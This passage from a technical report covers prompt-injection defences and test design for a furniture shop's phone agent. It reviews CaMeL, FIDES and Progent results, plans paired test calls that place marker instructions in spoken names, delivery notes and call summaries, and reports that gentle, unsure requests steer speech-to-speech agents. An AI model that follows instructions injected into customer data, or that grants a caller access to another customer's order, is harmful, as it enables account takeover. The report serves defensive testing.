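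One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot. They suggest either context minimisation or an action selector, which matches each request to a list of permitted ones. To stop a customer from acting on someone else's order, they would either ask for login details at the time of the action or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The second option is the server-held account number described above.

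Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think injection through the retailer's own data is unlikely as long as the chatbot doesn't read product reviews. That seems too optimistic for a phone agent that reads names and delivery notes, because customers write those too.

The principle also needs some adjustment for a phone line, because the call itself is the untrusted input. Applied strictly, the principle would prevent the agent from ever changing an order. The identity check allows an exception, because ordinary code decides whether the caller has passed. The paper's argument is based on design and includes no measurements, but researchers have built and tested systems that use some of these patterns.

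### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), it has a privileged model that processes only trusted instructions and a quarantined model that handles untrusted data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a policy. An instruction in a delivery note might corrupt what the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

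Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each request more expensive and would probably lengthen the pauses on a call.

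FIDES, from Microsoft, uses information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each item an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted. Combining trusted and untrusted items produces an untrusted result, so one untrusted delivery note makes the model's whole context untrusted. A policy can then allow a consequential tool call only while the context is trusted.

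A second label lists who may read an item. When two items are combined, only people who may read both may read the result. If Helen and the staff may read her order but only the staff may read a fraud note, only the staff may read a summary of both.

With labels alone, an agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it read a customer's note. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable, so the main model sees only the variable's name. The main model can ask a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether a delivery note mentions a side gate. A yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attack.

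By the researchers' own count, 152 AgentDojo injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents completed without an attack.

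| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel, but FIDES still completed only about half of the banking tasks. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

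Palumbo and colleagues tested FIDES's policy inside FORGE, also with GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 1.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.0% to 32.2%. Their own policy checks whether the user requested each action and where its values came from. With that policy, 1.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.3% of tasks. How an operator writes the rules can therefore matter as much as the system that enforces them.

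These designs assume that the user can be trusted, which fails on a customer line. Costa and colleagues' threat model treats the user's messages as trusted, and Palumbo and colleagues' policy authorises what the user has requested. If the thief called, CaMeL would turn the request into a program, and only a policy that required an identity check would stop it. The designs are useful for handling text from a verified caller's record.

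Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers have tested such systems mainly against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made many trained defences look stronger than they were. They tried a handwritten attack adapted to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one attack template on one small model.

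### Delay and misheard details

The checks take almost no time, far less than getting the details from the caller. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median delay was under a millisecond per decision, and the average conversation took less than 7% longer.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how accurately voice agents record single items such as names and phone numbers. An item counted as a success only if the agent recorded it exactly in all three test calls: an ordinary one, a noisy one and one with interruptions. The success rate across four voice set-ups ranged from 14 to 41%, while a text agent got every item right. When the researchers told the voice agents to use spelling and read-back, success rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, but each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

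Without the prescribed procedure, the agents succeeded on 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but on only 30% of personal names and 8% of email addresses. Rare names were among the harder items. A shop that can choose its identity questions should therefore prefer numbers and dates. Success also varied by 15 to 28 percentage points between each agent's best and worst caller voices, and the agents didn't check more carefully with the voices they understood least. Because the voices were synthetic, the results can't show which real customers would have trouble, but an exact check will clearly be harder for some callers than for others.

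Errors accumulate when an identity check asks for several details. In calls with three items, the agents recorded 75% of the individual items correctly but got all three right in only 53% of calls. Checking each item as it came in and allowing another try raised success on calls with several items from 64% to 82%. But an agent that checks each answer against the record also shows a thief which stolen details are correct. The shop can safely check the format of each item as it comes in, but it should compare the items with the record all at once.

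Some honest callers will therefore fail authentication. Bogavelli and colleagues found that one cascaded system built on Whisper authenticated callers in 60% of clean test conversations, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 did so in 93%. Some of the gap came from calls that broke off early. Among calls that ended properly, the rates were 73% and 94%.

Fixed formats can annoy even callers who follow them. In the telecom calls examined in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), speech recognition often got phone numbers wrong even though callers gave them in the requested format. The agents asked again and transferred more calls to staff.

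A more forgiving comparison helps. Meyer and colleagues used Soundex, an old method that treats names as equal if they start with the same letter and have similar consonants. In 1,027 of their 4,200 calls, the caller passed only because of Soundex. It still rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ. Soundex also accepts some names that are different, so a shop that uses it should rely mostly on the other details to verify the caller.

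### Free-text notes and unexpected requests

Some text that an agent handles has no fixed format. Helen's delivery note, for example, might say that the bell is broken and the neighbour has a key. The software can print the note on the courier's label without showing it to the model. If Helen asks what the note says, the software could insert the text into the spoken reply after the model has written the rest. Both approaches are simple, but neither lets the agent act on the note.

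If the agent has to understand the note, a quarantined model can sort it into categories such as "access problem" or "fragile item", but this loses the details about the broken bell and the neighbour's key. The alternative is to let the main model read the note and then block consequential actions for the rest of the call. That would prevent Helen from changing her address, even if she had rung to do so. Costa and colleagues saw this problem in their banking tests, where FIDES correctly blocked many tasks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

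Requests that no rule covers are harder still. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in which the agent had to change its plan after reading something new. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. Progent, which updates its permissions as it goes, completed between 3 and 25%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later comparison of defences, did not test CaMeL on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks.

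Most calls to a furniture shop are more predictable than that. The airline and retail tests suggest that rules can improve an agent's work when the business already knows what it permits. But Helen may ask for something the rules don't cover, such as keeping the desk at the shop for a month because her sale has fallen through. The tools don't offer that option, and an agent that could make up an option for Helen could also do so for the thief. The agent should pass her to a member of staff, so the shop still has to pay people to answer the phone.

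## How the separation can be tested

After the furniture shop adds fixed fields, identity checks and tool limits, it needs to test whether they work together on a call. Most published agent tests use text or honest callers, so the shop would have to combine methods from several of them. It should run the tests in a sandbox, a copy of its phone system that isn't connected to real orders or payments.

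### A sandbox with invented customers

The sandbox needs the live agent's model, prompt, speech software and tools, along with a database of invented customers. Two of them could be Ann Cole, who makes the test calls, and Peter Lund, whose account she shouldn't be able to access.

Every call should start from an identical copy of the database. Otherwise, an early attack that changed Peter's address could affect later calls and make their results impossible to interpret. In their utility test, Meyer and colleagues started each call with a fresh copy of the accounts and the clock frozen at the same time.

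The tester also needs a harmless action that an injected instruction can trigger. The shop could add a tool that puts a meaningless tag on a customer's account, and forbid the agent to use it until the caller passes the identity check. The tester then injects a marker instruction to add the tag. If the tag appears, the tester knows the instruction worked, and nobody had to write an attack that a thief could use.

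But a model may treat a tag differently from an address change. In the banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, models protected passwords much better than other personal data. So the shop should repeat some of the calls with its real address tool, using invented orders.

### Test calls in pairs

A tester could put a marker instruction or a false value in each kind of item that reaches the model. The table gives an example for each kind, with the ordinary content to compare it against.

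| Entry point | Marker instruction | False value | Ordinary content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | Within the request | Peter's order number | Ann's order number |
| Spoken name | After the name | Peter's name | Ann's name |
| Keypad digits | Not possible | Peter's order number | Ann's order number |
| Caller number | Not possible in a digits-only field | Peter's number | Ann's number |
| Caller name | In the name field | Peter's name | Ann's name |
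| Stored customer record | In the delivery note | A false account status | A note about a side gate |
| Notes from earlier calls | In the summary | A false report that Ann passed the identity check | An accurate summary |

That makes 12 combinations. The shop can enter a false caller number in its own test system, so nobody has to forge one on the public phone network.

The tester should keep separate results for the two kinds of content, because failures in each need different remedies. If an agent ignores every marker instruction but accepts Peter's phone number as proof that the caller is Peter, it needs a better identity rule.

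Each test call needs a matching call with the same voice, background noise, request and account, so that only the tested content differs. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes how to build prompt injection tests from ordinary agent tests, uses a similar comparison. It runs each task once without a payload and excludes any attack whose success condition is already met in that run. Otherwise, an agent's ordinary mistakes could count as successful attacks, such as when the hotel line read out its system prompt without being attacked.

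One ordinary run may not be enough to test a phone agent, because the same call can go differently each time. Bogavelli and colleagues analysed repeated calls and found that scores varied more between attempts at the same scenario than between different scenarios.

The shop can compare the pairs by counting those in which only one of the two calls ended with a forbidden tag. Suppose it was the marker call in nine pairs and the ordinary call in two. If the marker had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. For a split of nine to zero, the chance would be about 0.4%.

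With 300 pairs for each combination, the shop would make 7,200 calls. Meyer and colleagues measured average costs of $0.05 to $0.63 per call for the agent, without telephony or hosting. At those prices, the calls would cost about $380 to $4,600.

### Four stages to record

For every test call, the shop should record the answers to four questions separately:

1. Did the content survive speech recognition?
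2. Did it reach the model?
3. Did the model's behaviour change?
4. Did a forbidden tool call succeed?

At the first stage, the tester compares the script with the transcript. A false value has to be transcribed exactly, because a search for "Lunt" won't find Peter Lund's record. Typed content skips this stage. With a speech-to-speech agent, the transcript isn't reliable evidence of how the model interpreted the speech, but the tester can get a rough idea by asking the agent to read the same content back in separate calls.

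The second stage requires a log of everything the model read, because the shop's software may have rejected or shortened the content, or the agent may never have looked up the record that contained it. *MetaPI* records an attack as "not delivered" when the agent takes a different route from the ordinary run and never reaches the payload.

For the third stage, the tester needs a clear rule for what counts as a change. The judging instructions in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, count an injection as successful only if it influences the agent's actions or decisions. An agent that notices a strange instruction, quotes it and declines to follow it has not failed. Ann's agent fails this stage if it requests the tag, even if the server refuses.

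The fourth stage depends on the database and the details of the tool call. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, similarly separates an attacker's partial progress from reaching the goal. OpenAI recommends comparing the source audio, the caller's intent, the tool call and its arguments, the final state and the spoken confirmation. In its restaurant booking example, the errors to look for include a duplicate reservation and a confirmation spoken before the booking has gone through.

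A caller's impression is a poor substitute for these records. In the utility test by Meyer and colleagues, the simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed.

Suppose the shop makes 300 test calls with a marker instruction in the spoken name and gets these results:

| Stage reached | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
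| Test call made | 300 | 100% | – |
| Payload intact after speech recognition | 210 | 70% | 70% |
| Payload intact when it reached the model | 180 | 60% | 86% |
| Model's behaviour changed | 27 | 9% | 15% |
| Forbidden tool call succeeded | 9 | 3% | 33% |

The attack succeeded in 3% of all calls, but in 5% of the 180 calls that delivered the payload (95% confidence interval about 2.7 to 9.2%). The 5% rate measures how often the attack gets past the model and server once a payload arrives, and the 3% rate also reflects how often the current phone line delivers one. If the shop bought better speech recognition and every payload arrived intact, the overall rate could rise from 3% to 5% even though the model had become no easier to fool.

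The last row also points to a fault in the code. If the server requires a successful identity check, it should have refused all 27 requests, and the shop needs to find out why it allowed nine.

The shop can also test the server without the model by sending forbidden tool calls directly to the sandbox server from a session with no identity check. Cardinale (2026) writes in *Cage the Confused Deputy* that every control should hold even if the model is fully compromised, and this test checks whether the server meets that standard. Ordinary code is far more predictable than a model, so a few dozen well-chosen requests can reveal more about the server than hundreds of conversations.

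### An audit of a faulty benchmark

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, September 2026) audited a benchmark that didn't record whether its payloads were delivered. The benchmark tested text agents that worked with email, files and a database. Its software inserted a payload only if the scenario's description of its data source matched one of four exact phrases. Most didn't match, so 39 of 43 payloads (91%) never reached the agent. The software gave no warning, and each scenario still ran and counted as an attack.

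Payloads that never reach the agent can make it look much safer than it is. If an attack works half the time but only four of 43 payloads arrive, it will succeed about twice, for an apparent success rate of 5%.

A second fault in this benchmark skewed the results in the opposite direction. The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with it. An agent that ignored the payload and ran the user's own database query could therefore count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs and found that 21.7% succeeded when judged by the tool's name, compared with 1.2% when judged by the tool call's arguments.

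The benchmark originally gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an attack success rate of 62.8%. With both faults corrected, none of the 43 attacks worked. The payload reached the model in 41 of them, so missing payloads don't explain the low rate this time.

A test of a phone agent could easily repeat the second fault, because the agent would use the same address tool for honest callers and thieves. The scorer has to check whose order changed and which address the agent saved.

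Attacks on an agent can also fail because the agent can't do its job. One of the four models Shaw tried failed to make a valid tool call in any of ten simple tasks, so Shaw treated its security as unmeasurable rather than good. A phone agent that mishears every caller might never give a thief access, but it would also fail on ordinary calls, which would reveal the problem.

Shaw's corrected version of the test won't start if a payload's location doesn't exist, if the ordinary task would never read that location, or if the attacker's goal is impossible. It also saves every tool call with its arguments and result. The audit covers one benchmark with fixed attacks, and Shaw doesn't claim that the model with no failures is safe.

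### What zero successes prove

If each call has the same chance p of a successful attack, and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Calls with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
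| 50 | 5.8% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Aegis experiments used 50 calls per goal. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%. A rate of just 1% could matter on a phone line that anyone can call. If the attempts were independent, a thief who called 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper limit for a delivered payload also depends on how many calls delivered it. If only 180 of the shop's 300 calls did, the limit is 1.7%.

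Repeated calls are often less independent than they look. For its 300 calls, the shop might use ten payloads 30 times each, all in the same synthetic voice. If each payload either always works or never works, the shop has run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. Varying the wording, voice and account details would make the calls more informative.

The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies existing benchmarks by their attacks and warns that a good result on one benchmark doesn't show resistance to the wider range of attacks. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 different attack samples, but they all target an email assistant in four scenarios. Another benchmark, StepJack, spreads an attack over several pieces of text that work only in combination. A test that changes one field at a time would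 miss an attack split between the customer's name and the delivery note.

An attacker can also study the agent's replies and try something else. Nasr and colleagues did this to beat defences that had blocked nearly every standard attack. The shop should therefore run a second kind of test, in which people who know the defences may revise their approach after each call. It should report the number of attempts and the time allowed, and keep these results separate from those for the fixed list. The shop can add any attack that works to the fixed list for later tests.

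### Harm to honest callers

A defence can reduce attacks by turning honest customers away. The shop can measure this harm on the ordinary calls in each pair by recording how many callers pass the identity check, how many get the right result, how many reach a member of staff and how long the calls take.

Suppose a stricter name check cuts the success rate of attacks from 5% to 1%, but also cuts the share of honest callers who pass from 90% to 80%. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, then in 25,000 calls the stricter check would stop one more attack and turn away about 2,500 more honest callers. The shop might accept that for a bank transfer but not for a delivery date.

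τ-Voice and EVA-Bench provide the most useful designs for testing honest calls. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues used 114 retail tasks, 114 telecom tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the caller in a synthetic voice, and software compared the final database with the correct one. Text agents can do the same tasks, which makes it possible to measure what the switch to speech costs.

The researchers also added different kinds of difficulty to the retail calls, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks each company's speech-to-speech model completed.

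| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| With noise and a poorer line | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| With interruptions and side remarks | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| With all of these | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Accents hurt performance the most on average but hardly affected Google's model. A shop therefore can't use another company's results to predict which customers its own agent will fail.

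Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls from all three kinds of business. They blamed the agent for 77. The first serious mistake was a transcription error in 26 of these and a reasoning error in 29. Better speech recognition alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

Like background television, side remarks matter for security because the agent may act on speech that isn't meant for it. Across all the difficult calls, OpenAI's model correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people only 6% of the time.

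Ray and colleagues later reported that newer models do better, with the best score reaching 67% by April 2026, compared with 30% for a model from August 2025. The leading text models score about 85%.

EVA-Bench has 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare human resources and IT support. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each one five times and required the final database to match the correct one exactly. They also checked whether speech recognition got names, dates and codes right, because one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but barely changes the word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy.

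Cascaded systems that got fewer than 70% of these items right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Many cascaded systems also failed to respond when callers gave a very short answer or spelled something out. That is a particular problem for identity checks, where callers do both.

To test accents and noise, the researchers ran 90 of the scenarios three times in each condition. The French accent lowered cascaded systems' task completion by ten percentage points on average, and by 17 in the worst-affected system. Coffee shop noise also lowered it by ten points on average, and the accent and noise together lowered it by 19. The speech-to-speech systems lost about four points with noise and no more than five with both.

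The two studies had different results for accents. In τ-Voice, the retail task completion rate of GPT-Realtime-1.5, an OpenAI model tested in both studies, was 11 percentage points lower with accented callers. In EVA-Bench, no speech-to-speech model was significantly less accurate with an accented caller. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, which could explain some of the loss. But EVA-Bench used only one accented voice, so it may have missed accents that cause more trouble. The shop should test several accents common among its customers while keeping everything else the same. Both studies used synthetic voices, and recordings of real customers who agree to take part would be better.

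The type of noise also matters. In the utility test by Meyer and colleagues, agents completed 41.4% of calls with street noise, about the same as in quiet conditions, but only 27.4% with café chatter and far fewer with a television on. Background speech seems to be the main problem, so a test that uses only street noise could miss it.

One successful call is weak evidence of reliability. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met EVA-Bench's accuracy standard at least once in five attempts on 71% of scenarios. EVA-Bench estimated the model's chance of succeeding five times in a row at 28%, by raising its success rate on each scenario to the fifth power and averaging the results.

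The simulated caller causes some failures. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of conversations for this reason. If the shop discards calls in which the simulated caller made an error, it should discard the successful ones as well as the failures, as Meyer and colleagues did, or the agent will look better than it is. For each call it discards, the shop should also discard the other call in the pair.

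### TEAPOT and VoiceGoat

The tests so far assume that the shop already knows its entry points and tools, whereas TEAPOT starts at an earlier stage. According to *Teapot* (Cardinale, 2026), the method grew out of a security test of a voice-only system. Its initials stand for six phases: transcription, exploration, attack surface, prompt injection, output, and tool abuse.

The phases are in the order a tester works through them, while the shop's four stages follow one piece of content through a call. The transcription phase corresponds to the first stage, and the tool abuse phase to the last. Exploration and attack surface would help the shop complete its list of entry points before it makes any test calls.

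The four stages don't cover harmful speech, such as the card-line agents' hints about which identity detail was wrong. The output phase does, so the shop should also record whether the agent revealed anything it shouldn't have.

In a June 2026 conference talk, Cardinale (2026) included keypad tones and persuasion through tone of voice among the attacks to test. Earlier, in an online discussion of TEAPOT, Cardinale had reported under the name xmhatx (2026) that gentle, unsure requests often worked better than authoritative ones on speech-to-speech systems, and acknowledged that the method needed revising for such systems. Cardinale gave no figures, but the shop can easily test more than one tone of voice.

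TEAPOT is a guide for testers, not a benchmark, so it doesn't produce a score that the shop could compare with another company's.

The security conference RVAsec describes VoiceGoat, Cardinale's practice agent, as the first open-source agent of its kind. The shop could practise on it and also use it to check its own test equipment. Cardinale built VoiceGoat to be vulnerable, so if the test calls reveal no weakness in it, the equipment is probably faulty, and finding no weakness in the shop's own agent would be very little evidence that the agent is secure.

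### Transcripts, audio and real calls

The shop can run its test calls in three ways, which differ in cost and in how much of the system they cover.

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed transcript | The last three stages in a cascaded agent | Misheard words, accents, noise and interruptions |
| Audio sent directly to the agent | All four stages | The phone provider's processing and caller details |
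| Real phone call | All four stages on the actual line | Exact repetition, because the line varies |

Tests with typed transcripts cost little to run and are exactly repeatable, so they suit testing large numbers of calls and changes to the prompt. The shop learns little from them about a speech-to-speech agent, which may respond differently to the same words when they are spoken.

Audio tests can use synthetic or human speech. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only human recordings, paired with tasks that needed several tool calls. These recordings include the hesitations and corrections that synthetic callers often lack. But a recording can't react to an unexpected question, so the shop could use recordings for single answers, such as names and order numbers, and a simulated caller for whole conversations.

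*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) suggests keeping the original audio and marking the important word, so that the tester can alter only that part. The shop could add noise to Ann's surname and leave the rest of the call clear. If the identity check then failed, the tester would know that the noise on the surname was the cause. The paper also warns that testing whether an agent picks the right tool doesn't show whether the tool call runs and completes the task.

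Real calls are slower and harder to control, but only they include everything the phone provider does to the sound and the caller's details. The shop should call its own test number. An operator who used something like Willie Zhang's calling tool could add internal logs to the results, which an outside caller never sees.

Testers can use a fairly small number of real calls to check whether the audio tests were realistic. If 60% of payloads arrive intact in the audio tests and 30 of 50 arrive intact in real calls, the two rates agree. But the 95% confidence interval for the real calls is about 46% to 72%, so 50 calls can reveal only a large difference.

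### When to test again

The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or phone provider, using the four stages to decide where to concentrate. A new phone provider mainly affects the first two stages, because it may use a different codec or format caller details differently, and testing it requires real calls. A new prompt may put a customer's name in a different place, which affects the second and third stages. A new tool requires tests with direct requests to the server as well as conversations. A new model requires the full set of tests, including the ordinary calls, because it may resist attacks better but mishear more names.

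A supplier can also change a hosted service without telling its customers. The shop can watch for this by running the same short set of test calls every week, even when it has changed nothing itself.

Comparing only the final success rates may miss a real change. Suppose an attack succeeds in nine of 300 calls in the first round and 18 of 300 in the next. The rate has doubled, but by the usual 5% standard the difference could still be due to chance. If the number of calls in which the model's behaviour changed also doubled, from 27 to 54 of the 180 that delivered the payload, chance would be very unlikely to explain that increase. The shop would then know that the model had become easier to steer, even if the server still refused most of its requests.
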